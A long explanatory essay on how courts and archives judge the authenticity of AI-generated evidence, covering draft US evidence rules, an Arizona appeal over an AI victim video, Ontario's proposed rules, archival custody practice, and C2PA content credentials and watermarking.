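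The committee has a weaker answer on disclosure. In U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a witness notes that many other products run on ChatGPT and asks whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code whenever someone relied on one of them. Under the redraft's note, judges would consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how the process works, including the kind a human expert would disclose. The note does not specify how a party would get this information from a developer that is not part of the lawsuit. If developers refuse, a strict reading of the note would exclude a good deal of useful evidence, while a lenient reading would admit evidence that the opponent cannot test.

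The redraft refers to AI because most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Its definition of AI comes from a 2020 statute and covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives and so influences a real or virtual environment. A spam filter arguably fits that definition, so the new wording has probably changed the argument about scope but not ended it.

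### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes a different remedy in an article forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He thinks the existing rules can handle forgeries and experts who use AI, but leave a gap for ordinary witnesses who repeat what a program told them. For example, no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

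If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the officer generally could not repeat it in court, because it would be hearsay. ChatGPT's answer is not hearsay because the federal rules limit hearsay to statements by people. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI, which would then be inadmissible unless a party could show that an exception applied, as with human statements.

This would cover the council summary, which Rule 707 probably misses. A resident who offered the summary to prove how the committee voted would be offering hearsay, and would need an exception, such as the one for business records. But if the council had adopted the text as its minutes, the resident could use it against the council, because the rules already let a party's opponent rely on statements the party has adopted. This result seems sensible because the summary would get its legal force from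 the people who took responsibility for it.

Bellin's scheme can work even though nobody can cross-examine a program, since hearsay law already admits many statements by people who never come to court. The harder problem is that some hearsay exceptions exist for reasons that do not apply to software. Courts admit what people blurt out in shock because the speakers have had little time to invent a lie, and admissions that damage the speaker because people seldom make those up. For software, judges would have to rely more on the exceptions for routine records and for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply the trustworthiness exception to a face match, a judge would need to ask about error rates and testing, much as she would under Rule 707.

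### The Arizona victim video

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. After a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played the judge a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke words she had written. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the figure introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" and told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

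The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI," and called the forgiveness genuine. He then sentenced the defendant to ten and a half years, the maximum. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

Horcasitas appealed in May 2025. The state and the family answered that the video was openly the sister's work and no different from others that families show at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The three judges held that the video was unreliable because it presented what Wales imagined her brother would think as his own voice. The figure in the video had also called itself a true representation of him. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. They could not tell exactly how the video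 had affected the sentence but had no doubt that it played a role.

The video was authentic in the sense that it was what Wales said it was, a likeness of her brother, Pelkey, that she had made with AI. But it was unreliable as evidence of his views. Although the video was accurately labeled and the judge was experienced, he spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" as something he had just seen. This is a serious problem for any reform that relies mainly on disclosure. Anyone can also remove the label by cutting the opening seconds, which leaves a deepfake.

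Neither federal draft would have helped. Nobody passed the video off as genuine footage, it offered nothing like an expert opinion, and the federal rules of evidence do not generally apply at sentencing. The appeals court corrected the error under existing law, comparing the video with the gravesite photographs in a 2013 Arizona case, even though the defence had not objected. But the correction took almost 17 months. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that her brother's sentiment had not changed and that only the method of delivery would. She is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, where the judge will know that she is the one speaking.

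### Louisiana, California and Ontario

American states have not settled on a common approach. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. In the same year, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 11, which would have required the state's Judicial Council to review AI's effect on evidence and develop any court rules it found necessary, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

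Unlike Rule 901(c), Louisiana's duty applies even when the other side suspects nothing. A lawyer who has to ask a client where a recording came from may discover a fake that no opponent would have challenged. But a careful lawyer can still believe a client who lies well, and the duty does not help when people represent themselves, as they often do in family disputes.

Ontario is preparing civil rules that address both gaps. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes a draft by a committee under Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal. When a party discloses that AI produced its evidence, the court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to support the evidence's validity and reliability. Undisclosed AI-generated evidence would be presumed inadmissible.

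Prompts caused particular difficulty because they can distort an answer and reveal a lawyer's strategy. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the employee's lack of productivity, which would produce materially different answers. The draft leaves disclosure of prompts to the judge's discretion, but Lauwers warns that a court may refuse the evidence if a party withholds them. That risk gives parties a practical reason to preserve their prompts and other paradata, which neither American draft does as directly.

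The presumption against undisclosed AI content is of limited help because it takes effect only after a court has found that AI made the item, which is usually the hard part. It could also count against honest records. A company might offer ten-year-old minutes without knowing that software had drafted them, because the secretary who used it has left and nobody made a note. Unless judges readily lift the presumption in such cases, it will penalize poor record-keeping as well as fraud.

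Ontario's courts, like American courts, are writing rules mostly for problems they expect. The most common AI problems Lauwers sees on appeal are invented citations and altered quotations in lawyers' submissions, which are not evidence. His committee had amended its proposals and sent them to the province's attorney general, and he expected a revised text in November 2026. The Canadian Judicial Council has issued guidance that creates no new law. According to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), the guidance tells judges to apply existing principles and to decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence. It cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

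### The federal drafts since May 2026

In May 2026 the US committee decided to consult technical experts and lawyers on both drafts before going further. It scheduled the discussion for its October 15 meeting in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a business-backed group, describes the purpose of the discussion in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* as deciding whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable as technology changes.

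The day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could create problems for American courts. If OpenAI is right that detection is unreliable, the first step of Rule 901(c) becomes harder to satisfy, because a challenger could rarely prove fabrication from the file itself and would need outside evidence, such as the phone records in the voicemail case.

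The project nevertheless appears to be stalling. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee has agreed that the redrafted Rule 707 would need another round of public comment. If approved, the rule must then pass through the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The earliest date would be December 2029, because amendments to the federal rules normally take effect on December 1.

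Shelving draft Rule 707 would matter more than shelving draft Rule 901(c). The committee was already holding Rule 901(c) in reserve, and courts can require an initial showing of fakery on their own authority, as Iowa's has. Rule 707 addresses a gap that the committee itself has identified in the present rules. Without it, or something like Bellin's alternative, some judges will examine a face match offered by a detective who only ran the software and others won't, depending in part on whether the defence thinks to object.

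## The view that trust comes from the keeper of the record

Archivists start work on records much earlier than judges, who usually see a disputed record only after somebody has sued. For archivists, the best reason to trust a record is its history: who made it, in the course of what work, where they filed it and who has looked after it since. Its appearance matters less. Generative AI strengthens this argument, because software can now imitate the look of almost any document, but a forger in 2050 cannot easily add a file to the list of what an archive received in 2030.

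### From charters to archives

Archivists trace their methods to Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk whose *De re diplomatica* (1681) set out to establish whether charters were authentic, according to *Diplomatics and Archives*. Littera Visigothica's *The Birth of Diplomatics* describes the quarrel that provoked him. A Jesuit scholar, Daniel Papebroch, had cast doubt on old charters held by Benedictine houses, which often relied on such documents to prove they owned their land. Mabillon replied with six books of method, in which he compared the handwriting, seals, wording and dating of a doubtful charter with those of undoubted ones from the same time and place.

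The founder of the discipline studied how documents looked because their appearance was evidence of the procedure that produced them. A royal writing office had its own habits in any given decade, and a forger working three centuries later seldom knew them all. Under *ius archivi*, an early modern legal doctrine, a document gained credit because it came from a public authority's archive. *New Disciplines of Authenticity and Authority* (2019), a chapter in a history of European archives, treats the two approaches together. Each can catch forgeries that the other misses, since a skilled forger may have no access to the archive and a dishonest clerk with access may get the wording wrong. But a language model given a city's published minutes can already reproduce their wording and layout, so trust in new records depends mostly on the archive that keeps them.

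Nineteenth-century archivists added the principle of *respect des fonds*, keeping one creator's records together and documenting how they relate, so a forged invoice has to agree with the order, the delivery note and the ledger filed around it. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson, who thought the history of archives left them free "from the suspicion of having been tampered with." He reasoned that clerks kept these papers to do their jobs, with no thought of persuading posterity. This is often true of invoices but less true of minutes, whose authors know that opponents and reporters will read them.

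### InterPARES and the digital record

Luciana Duranti applied Mabillon's discipline to digital records, above all through InterPARES, the international project on preserving them that she has led since 1998. Five successive Canadian grants have funded the project, according to her *Diplomatica* (2025). In *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records* (2008), she writes that archivists can use the method to judge whether existing records are trustworthy, and organisations can use it when they design forms, procedures and filing systems.

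According to Duranti's *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* (2009), a digital record must have an identifiable context, identifiable people or bodies in roles such as author and addressee, and explicit links to other records. It must also take part in or support some action, and have a fixed form and stable content. The last two requirements exclude much of what appears on a screen. If a meeting assistant composes a fresh answer each time somebody asks what the committee decided, there is no record until a person saves one answer and files it.

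In the project's first phase, InterPARES researchers concluded that archives cannot preserve a digital record as they do parchment, because a computer rebuilds the record from stored data whenever someone opens it. An archive can preserve only the ability to reproduce the record, and it has to show that its reproductions are faithful. The keeper's conduct therefore becomes part of the evidence. For this reason, InterPARES defines a trusted custodian as a neutral third party that can show that it has no reason to alter the records or let others do so, and that it knows how to keep them authentic. Duranti notes that a similar idea had developed in electronic contracting, where trading partners needed someone to keep the records of the data they exchanged.

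More recent research has found systems that fit this view badly. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, reports on a study of a "digital twin" (a virtual model of campus buildings) at Carleton University in Ottawa. Sensors feed live data to software that helps run the heating and ventilation. The researchers found that many of the records were changing constantly, so nobody could preserve them as they were. Several organisations each had authority over part of the system, but none governed all of it. An archive could save snapshots, but somebody would first have to decide which archive was responsible.

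### What an archive does with a file

Suppose an American city uses AI to draft the minutes of a planning meeting in 2026 and transfers the audio, the AI draft and the approved minutes to its archive in 2036. The city sends a list with each file's name, format and hash. The archivist checks the delivery against the list, scans it for viruses and writes an accession record of what arrived, when, from which office, on whose authority and with what restrictions. From that date the archive is responsible for anything that happens to the files.

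The archivist then checks fixity by recomputing each hash and comparing it with the city's. Matching hashes show that the move didn't change the files. If the city never computed any hashes, the archivist makes the first set, which can show only that nothing has changed since 2036. Guidelines from the National Digital Stewardship Alliance, which Murray and Sternfeld summarise, start with basic hash checks and add a check whenever staff move or copy a file. At the higher levels, archives keep an audit trail of the checks and repair damaged files, which requires an undamaged copy. The log should give the date and result of each check and describe any repair.

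Next, the archivist describes the files, documenting who made them, why, and how they are related. For example, the draft came from the audio, and the minutes came from the draft. Many archives structure this information with PREMIS, a preservation metadata standard that also covers what later happens to a file. Murray and Sternfeld think an archive should be able to state who wrote the content, with which software and on what date, how it reached the repository and where it is stored. Archivists who use AI to write descriptions can also say so. The standard format for library catalogues already has a field for marking data that a machine generated wholly or in part.

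Eventually the audio format falls out of use, and the archivist converts the recording to a newer one. Because conversion changes the hash, the link between the two files now depends on the archive's notes about which file it converted, what program and settings it used, who compared the results, what was lost, and the new file's hash. A careful archive also keeps the original so that someone can repeat the conversion. A digital signature on the original will not match the new file, so the archivist should record that the signature was valid before the conversion or have the new file signed.

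Most readers will get an access copy, such as a compressed recording or minutes with a resident's address removed. Archive staff document which preserved file the copy came from and what they changed. The archive may also certify the copy, although practice is still developing. In *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, Potter, Brador and Murray (2025) report that their working group's open questions include how to certify that a copy is accurate and complete, and how to show that a redacted record is authentic.

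These procedures are good at catching accidents and clumsy tampering, but they are much weaker against a dishonest archive, because the same staff may control the files, the hashes and the log. Once an archive has migrated a recording and discarded the original, a researcher has little except the archive's own account to connect the new file to the old one.

### Paradata for AI-written records

A record's description usually gives its author and date. If software drafted the text, a reader also needs paradata, which is information about how the drafting worked. Duranti distinguishes paradata from metadata, which helps people find, display and analyse a record, and from "explainable AI," which concerns why a system produced a particular output. Paradata also covers organisational matters, such as AI policy and staff training.

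For the planning meeting, the most useful paradata would be:

| Paradata | Example | What it helps a later reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The drafting tool, its release and its settings on that date | Whether that version had known faults, such as confusing speakers |
| Prompt | An instruction to list decisions and leave out debate | Whether the city or the software was responsible for an omission |
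| Source material | The audio, the agenda and the list of members | Whether the draft matches what people said |
| Human edits | The draft and the approved text, with the editor's name and the date of each change | Who took responsibility for the wording |

Suppose the draft records that the committee approved an application, but the final minutes record that it deferred a decision. If only the minutes survive, it is hard to refute a developer who claims that a clerk altered the outcome. But if the edit history shows that an officer made the change the next morning and cited a point in the audio, a reader can listen to that passage and decide who is right.

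The audio settles this dispute, and the edit history only directs the reader to it. The prompt and model version would not let anyone reliably regenerate the draft because, as Murray and Sternfeld point out, it is often impossible to recreate an exact output, so the archive must keep the draft itself. A supplier may also refuse to disclose its training data. Paradata is as easy to forge as the minutes, so it needs the same protection from the day it is created.

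### What national archives tell officials to keep

The US National Archives and Records Administration told federal agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on August 21, 2026, that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what officials do with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system. A meeting summary is likely to be a record if staff circulate it or treat it as the official account, but probably not if one employee keeps it as a private reminder. Saved prompts are likely to be records if staff circulate them or use them for official business. Text that remains only on a service such as ChatGPT or Claude may not have reached the agency.

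Even when AI material is a record, agencies may not have to keep it for long. NARA lets them destroy "intermediary" records as soon as staff have used them to create a later record. An AI draft used to write official minutes would often seem to qualify. Agencies can also discard some records they need for less than 180 days. For records kept longer, the retention period depends on the kind of document, so a final report has the same period whether a person or a program wrote it.

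The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in September 2026, also ties retention to importance. Agencies should keep AI outputs that become final records, contribute substantially to significant ones, or give evidence of a decision or a high-risk activity. They should also keep prompts and sources when needed to explain such an output. But they may destroy a draft Copilot transcript of a routine, low-level meeting once they have accepted and filed the formal minutes. The guidance warns that keeping too much makes authoritative records harder to find, slows freedom of information requests and leaves sensitive material exposed for longer.

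It is stricter about text that nobody has checked. If an agency files an AI transcript without review, the title or notes should state that AI generated it and that its content is unconfirmed. Decades later, that label could help a historian more than a long technical log would. The National Archives of Australia also sees a greater need to keep evidence when AI makes decisions or acts on its own. This evidence includes the instructions officials gave an AI agent and logs of what it did.

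Both archives have good reasons for not keeping every chat, but their approach makes officials judge a meeting's importance soon after it happens. A routine planning decision can become the centre of a corruption case 15 years later. If staff have by then destroyed the audio, the draft and the prompt, the archive can still show that it has the approved minutes, but readers have much less to test them against. InterPARES researchers recommend paradata so that readers can make such tests, but the official rules allow agencies to destroy much of it in ordinary cases. For any minutes they intend to keep permanently, agencies could also keep the draft and its edit history, which would cost little and preserve most of the benefit.

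### The February 2026 white paper

Murray and Sternfeld wrote their white paper for the C2PA for G+LAM Community of Practice, a group of government bodies, libraries, archives and museums led by the Library of Congress. The group is named after the C2PA standard for provenance metadata, but Murray and Sternfeld reject the idea that any one standard or tool can solve the problem. They call C2PA an extension of existing archival practice, "not a replacement."

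The main weakness it identifies in that practice is that an archive's evidence stays in the archive. When somebody copies a photograph to a news site or social network, the platform may strip its metadata, and a resized version will not match the archive's hash. Even if the archive's account of the photograph is accurate, people looking at the copy cannot see that account. A signed statement attached to the copy could show them which repository released the photograph and whether AI had processed it.

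To attach such statements, small institutions would need new software and training, and could come to depend on suppliers whose systems they do not understand. Details in them, such as a creator's name or the coordinates of a photograph, could endanger people. Murray and Sternfeld also worry that readers will mistake an automated provenance label for an endorsement of the content.

The white paper's proposals are general. It recommends more research, partnerships between institutions, pressure on technology companies to meet archives' needs, and faster sharing of results, including failures, but it offers no procedure that an archivist could adopt soon. It also asserts that public scepticism about digital content has not yet spread to heritage institutions, but cites no survey. If that is wrong, the archivists' view is weaker than the paper acknowledges, because it depends on people trusting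 the archive.

### Old documents in American courts

American evidence law already bases some trust on how a record was kept. Rule 901(b)(8) accepts a document as authentic if it is at least 20 years old, raises no suspicion and was where one would expect to find it. The original drafters took this rule from the common law and extended it to electronic data. They explained in their note that appearance matters less for such data and custody matters more, which is very close to what archivists argue. They also shortened the traditional period of 30 years, partly because they thought few frauds remain worthwhile for as long as 20.

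The contents of an authenticated document may still be hearsay. Rule 803(16) used to exempt statements in any authenticated document at least 20 years old from the hearsay rule. By the 2010s, emails and web pages from the 1990s were starting to reach that age, and the federal rules committee feared that parties would use the exception to bring in large amounts of unreliable electronic material. It first proposed abolishing the exception. After lawyers objected, it chose a cutoff date instead. Since December 2017, the exception has covered only documents prepared before January 1, 1998.

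Suppose a party to a land dispute offers the city's 2026 minutes in 2050. The minutes are 24 years old and come from the city archive, where a court would expect to find them. If their condition raises no suspicion, the judge can treat them as authentic without hearing from anyone who attended the meeting. The ancient-documents exception to the hearsay rule will never apply to them, because it covers only documents prepared before 1998.

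The approved minutes could probably be admitted under the separate exception for public records, which covers a public office's account of its own activities. A company's minutes would more likely need the business-records exception. That exception requires a custodian or another qualified person to testify or certify that someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the meeting, and that the company routinely made and kept such records. If the company dissolved in 2035, it may be hard to find anyone who can do this. A private email from 2026 alleging that the developer bribed the committee's chair would fit neither exception. To use it as proof of the bribe, a party would probably have to persuade the judge that the statement was trustworthy enough for the residual exception.

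Like ChatGPT's answer in Bellin's example, the program's own summary of the vote in the unreviewed AI draft is not hearsay, although remarks it quotes from councillors may be. Oddly, a party could therefore authenticate the draft by its age and location and avoid the hearsay objection that would probably exclude the email. The draft's age and location don't show that the software reported the vote correctly, though the judge might still exclude it for another reason.

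The age of a digital file is also harder to prove than the age of a paper document. Old paper and ink show physical signs of age, but a forger in 2049 can give a new file any creation date. The archive's accession record would be good evidence that the minutes existed in 2036, only 14 years before the trial. For the first six of the 20 years, the party would need a dated backup or a published copy from the city's own systems. If the city had transferred the minutes by 2030, the archive's evidence could have covered the whole period.

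### Forged, altered and missing records

The years before transfer are the most serious gap in the archivists' case. An official who replaces a transcript in 2027 can send the false version to the archive in 2036, and every later hash will match the forgery. This delay can be long. RIMPA (2026), an Australian association for records managers, cites a 17% rate for the transfer of national archives within 15 years. It suggests the reasons may include cost, continuing use and reluctance to give up custody. An agency that keeps its records during this time is not a neutral third party, because they may expose its mistakes.

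Long custody does not prove that a record is genuine. Medieval monasteries held forged charters, some of which their own monks had made. Forgers can get material into modern archives too. In 2005 the UK National Archives learned that someone had planted forged wartime documents in its files, and its investigation eventually found 29. Forensic tests had exposed the forgery by showing that some of the letterheads came from a laser printer, which did not exist during the war. A complete list of hashes would make an added file easier to detect in a digital archive, but there would be no ink to test.

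An archive can also alter material itself. In January 2020 the US National Archives apologised for blurring signs critical of President Trump in a photograph of the 2017 Women's March that it displayed outside an exhibition. The incident shows that a professional archive can have a reason to change a picture, and InterPARES says a trusted custodian must have no such reason. It does not show that the archive's holdings were unsafe, because the photograph was a licensed image and not one of its records. However, national archives belong to the governments whose conduct their records document, and a government determined to rewrite those records could replace the staff who objected.

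One remedy is to have archives check each other. Project ARCHANGEL, a British study from 2017 to 2019, put hashes and notes about archival files on a blockchain, a shared ledger that several institutions maintain together. If one archive secretly changed a file, the others would still hold the old hash. The team also tested video fingerprints that survived a change of format but revealed tampering. According to Murray and Sternfeld, the test covered at most 256 minutes of audiovisual material, and the system needs several institutions with the staff and equipment to maintain it. The system would reveal tampering after a file was registered, but it would not detect false content already in the file.

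A surviving hash cannot restore a lost record. In June 1922, during the Irish Civil War, an explosion and fire at the Public Record Office in Dublin destroyed centuries of documents. Copies kept elsewhere protect against such a loss better than any improvement in documentation, and digital files are cheap to copy.

Most records never reach an archive. According to *Using AI to manage the digital heap*, British law requires government organisations to transfer records of historical value, which leaves out most of what they produce. Companies generally keep their own files, and families keep theirs on phones. The victim in *Amyda* had a video from an unknown device, and no archivist could have supplied its missing history. Organisations can apply archivists' methods from the moment they create a record, by preventing changes to its content, linking it to related files and giving a copy to someone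 with no stake in it. A person who films an assault on a phone has no records office to do this, so they need evidence of origin that begins with the recording itself.

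## The view that records should carry signed proof of origin

The developers of provenance standards want the device or program that creates a file to sign it immediately, before anyone has a reason to dispute it. They expect files to become harder to judge by inspection later, because visible flaws like those in the *Mendones* videos are becoming rarer and a forger can keep trying until none remain. A digital signature can be checked without relying on such flaws.

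In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic media to eventually outnumber authentic media, and most files to mix the two. They want to prioritize "certifying reality itself." People with genuine recordings usually want to be believed, so they have a reason to sign them, while forgers have no reason to label their fakes. Microsoft co-founded the main signing standard and has an interest in its success, although the study openly acknowledges the standard's weaknesses.

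The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

### How a camera signs a photograph

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a planning committee's chair shaking hands with a developer outside a meeting. Her camera supports Content Credentials, so when she presses the shutter, it writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds, two of which every file must have. One describes what happened to the file, in this case that the camera created it, and the other contains a hash of the picture. Others can give the camera model, settings, time and place.

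The camera then builds a claim, a short data structure that lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the Content Credential, technically called a manifest, which is usually stored in the image file. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches its hash. If someone changes the recorded time, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. Changing the claim itself invalidates the signature.

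A reader also needs to know whose key signed the file. The camera attaches a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the key. Checking software traces the certificate back to that authority and looks for the authority on C2PA's trust list. Software that conforms to the standard must consult this list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. If the authority is missing, the file may still be intact, but the software cannot treat the signer as known.

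The date in the manifest comes from the camera's own clock, which Canon (2026) does not guarantee to be accurate. An outside time-stamping authority can give better evidence by signing a statement that the exact file and manifest existed at a given moment. The picture must have been taken by then, but it may be days older if the camera had no internet connection to get a timestamp sooner.

### From the camera to the published crop

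At the newspaper, an editor opens the photograph, crops it and darkens the corners. Following C2PA's implementation guidance, the editing program adds a second manifest that lists these actions and identifies the original photograph as the parent of the edited one. The program hashes the edited picture and signs the new manifest's claim with its own key, leaving the camera's manifest attached.

A published picture file usually does not include the original pixels, so a reader cannot check them against the camera's hash. The editing program does this check when it opens the original file and stores the result, so the reader has to trust the program as well as the camera. The newspaper can then add its name in an identity assertion, which it signs with a separate certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, but does not judge the quality or truth of what they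 publish. Websites often produce several sizes of each picture, and the newspaper has to sign every one.

Suppose the full frame showed the chair greeting a line of 20 residents, and the crop left only the developer. Every signature would be valid and the manifest would correctly list a crop, but readers would get a false impression. They would need the original to correct it. The news agency AFP tested a way to provide this during the 2024 US elections. It stored signed originals from a prototype Nikon camera on a secure server, then gave each edited picture a hidden watermark that linked to the original. Anyone with a particular browser plug-in could decode the watermark and open the original, which AFP (2025) compares to checking a film negative. But a newspaper will sometimes have good reasons to withhold the full frame, for example if it shows a child's face.

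### What a valid credential proves

Like any digital signature, a valid credential shows only which key signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It doesn't show that the handshake was spontaneous or that the caption names the right developer. A camera will also sign a photo of a screen, whatever the screen displays.

Even the narrower guarantee has failed in practice. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later, one approved checking tool still labelled the signature valid, another labelled it invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The researchers also altered the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without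 a warning because the phone's hash did not cover that field. They replaced the timestamp in another file. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

IPTC says recent versions of the standard have fixed the problems found in early ones. But Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions up to 2.4, the version IPTC directs readers to, so their warning is the better guide. It applies most strongly to readers who see a badge and look no further. A forensic expert in a lawsuit can look up the revocation and check which fields the hash covers, and may still get useful evidence from an imperfect credential.

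The camera is another weak point. Young and colleagues think that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence evidence of origin, and that manufacturers need to put the signing process in a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware. Under version 2.3 and later, certificates indicate how secure the signing device is. Checking tools could use this to distinguish a well-protected camera from one its owner could easily tamper with.

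### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software hides in a picture or recording by making changes too small for people to notice. A matching detector estimates whether the pattern is there. Unlike metadata, the mark can survive a screenshot, but it holds far less information, often only an identifier. Google DeepMind's SynthID puts such marks in AI output.

A SynthID watermark can show that a picture came from a participating AI system, while a camera's signature can support the conclusion that it began as a photograph. As long as every major AI company marks its output and few cameras sign theirs, a missing watermark is more informative than a missing signature. Even then, an unmarked picture may be fake, because forgers can use software that adds no watermark or remove one that was added. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks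 almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

A dishonest person can also use the marks to discredit something genuine. The committee's chair could use an AI editor to change a few leaves in the background of the handshake photograph, then circulate the result. The edited copy would truthfully carry an AI mark. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They recommend that checking sites show which part of a picture someone edited, so that readers can see that only the leaves changed.

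Manifests and watermarks work better together. If a publisher keeps a copy of the manifest online and puts its identifier in a watermark, a reader who finds the picture without metadata can use the watermark to recover the manifest. Young and colleagues would show the public only results that lead to a valid manifest. They would leave fingerprints, which match similar-looking files and are sometimes wrong, to investigators who can check each result by eye.

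The technology is weaker for text, which includes most minutes and reports. Paraphrasing can destroy a text watermark, and detectors do badly on short passages. A clerk who thoroughly rewrites an AI draft could accidentally remove the watermark. If it survives, it shows that AI had some part in the wording, but a reader of council minutes mainly wants to know who approved them. The council's signature on the final PDF would be better evidence of that.

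### Who uses these tools

On May 19, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that its products conformed to C2PA, that its images would also carry SynthID, and that the public could try a tool for checking them. The tool draws no conclusion if it finds neither signal. OpenAI extended watermarking to audio in July and announced in October that it was expanding the work to text in the EU. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives the model and the time of generation, which are among the paradata archivists want to keep.

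Google has used SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos and is adding checks to Search, Gemini and Chrome, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. Google has also built Content Credentials into its Pixel phones, and YouTube uses them to identify videos shot with a camera.

Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon sell cameras that can sign pictures, though these are mainly expensive models. Canon began offering a system for newsrooms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026. Reuters had tested the two cameras that the system supports and found that they produced signed data reliably. Owners have to pay to activate the feature. Phones matter more for unexpected events such as assaults, because few witnesses carry a professional camera. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds signed data to images edited with AI, but this doesn't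 help someone show that a video is unedited.

The broadcaster France Télévisions signs its daily news programme. IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the expense to come from fitting signing into a newsroom's existing systems. Most readers would not notice the credentials, because browsers do not display them without a plug-in. LinkedIn shows a badge on signed pictures but removes the metadata from the copy it displays, so a reader cannot check that copy independently.

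### Legal force in the United States and the EU

A digital signature does not replace the certificate that American courts expect from a qualified person under Rule 902. Since December 2017, that person has been able to certify that an electronic process produces accurate results, under Rule 902(13), or that copied data matches its source, under Rule 902(14), if the other side gets notice. A technician who certified the handshake file could use the Content Credential to help explain how the camera made and signed it. Neither rule gives the credential any effect by itself, and the opponent can still argue that the picture is misleading.

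In one example from C2PA's explainer, a human rights defender films police violence, and the verified credential improves the footage's chances of being admitted in court. In American federal courts the improvement would usually be small, because the ordinary standard for authenticity is low. A credential would more often affect how much weight the jury gave the footage. It could matter more to admissibility at the second step of draft Rule 901(c), where the proponent has to persuade the judge.

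The EU's eIDAS Regulation gives some electronic signatures more legal force than others. A court cannot reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest grade, a qualified signature. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one and requires a certificate from a supervised provider and a secure device for creating the signature. Organisations can use a qualified seal, and courts then presume that the file is intact and its stated origin is correct. Courts also presume that a qualified timestamp gives the right date and time.

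C2PA compares its timestamps and certificate checks to recognised EU signature levels, but similar technology does not make a signature qualified. C2PA also has its own trust list, separate from the EU's. An ordinary camera signature on the handshake photograph would therefore be admissible but would carry no presumption in its favour. A council in the EU could put a qualified seal on its approved minutes today, which would give them stronger legal backing than the photograph.

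Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2, 2026 for those already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Content already circulating before August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A voluntary code, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out practical steps for companies and, IPTC notes, recommends combining watermarks with C2PA metadata.

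The marking duty doesn't establish what courts should conclude from an unmarked file, which could be genuine, older than the rule or stripped of its mark. California's AI Transparency Act goes further towards certifying genuine recordings. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the Act will require manufacturers of cameras, phones and recorders produced for sale in the state from 2028 to let users attach provenance data.

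### Genuine records without credentials

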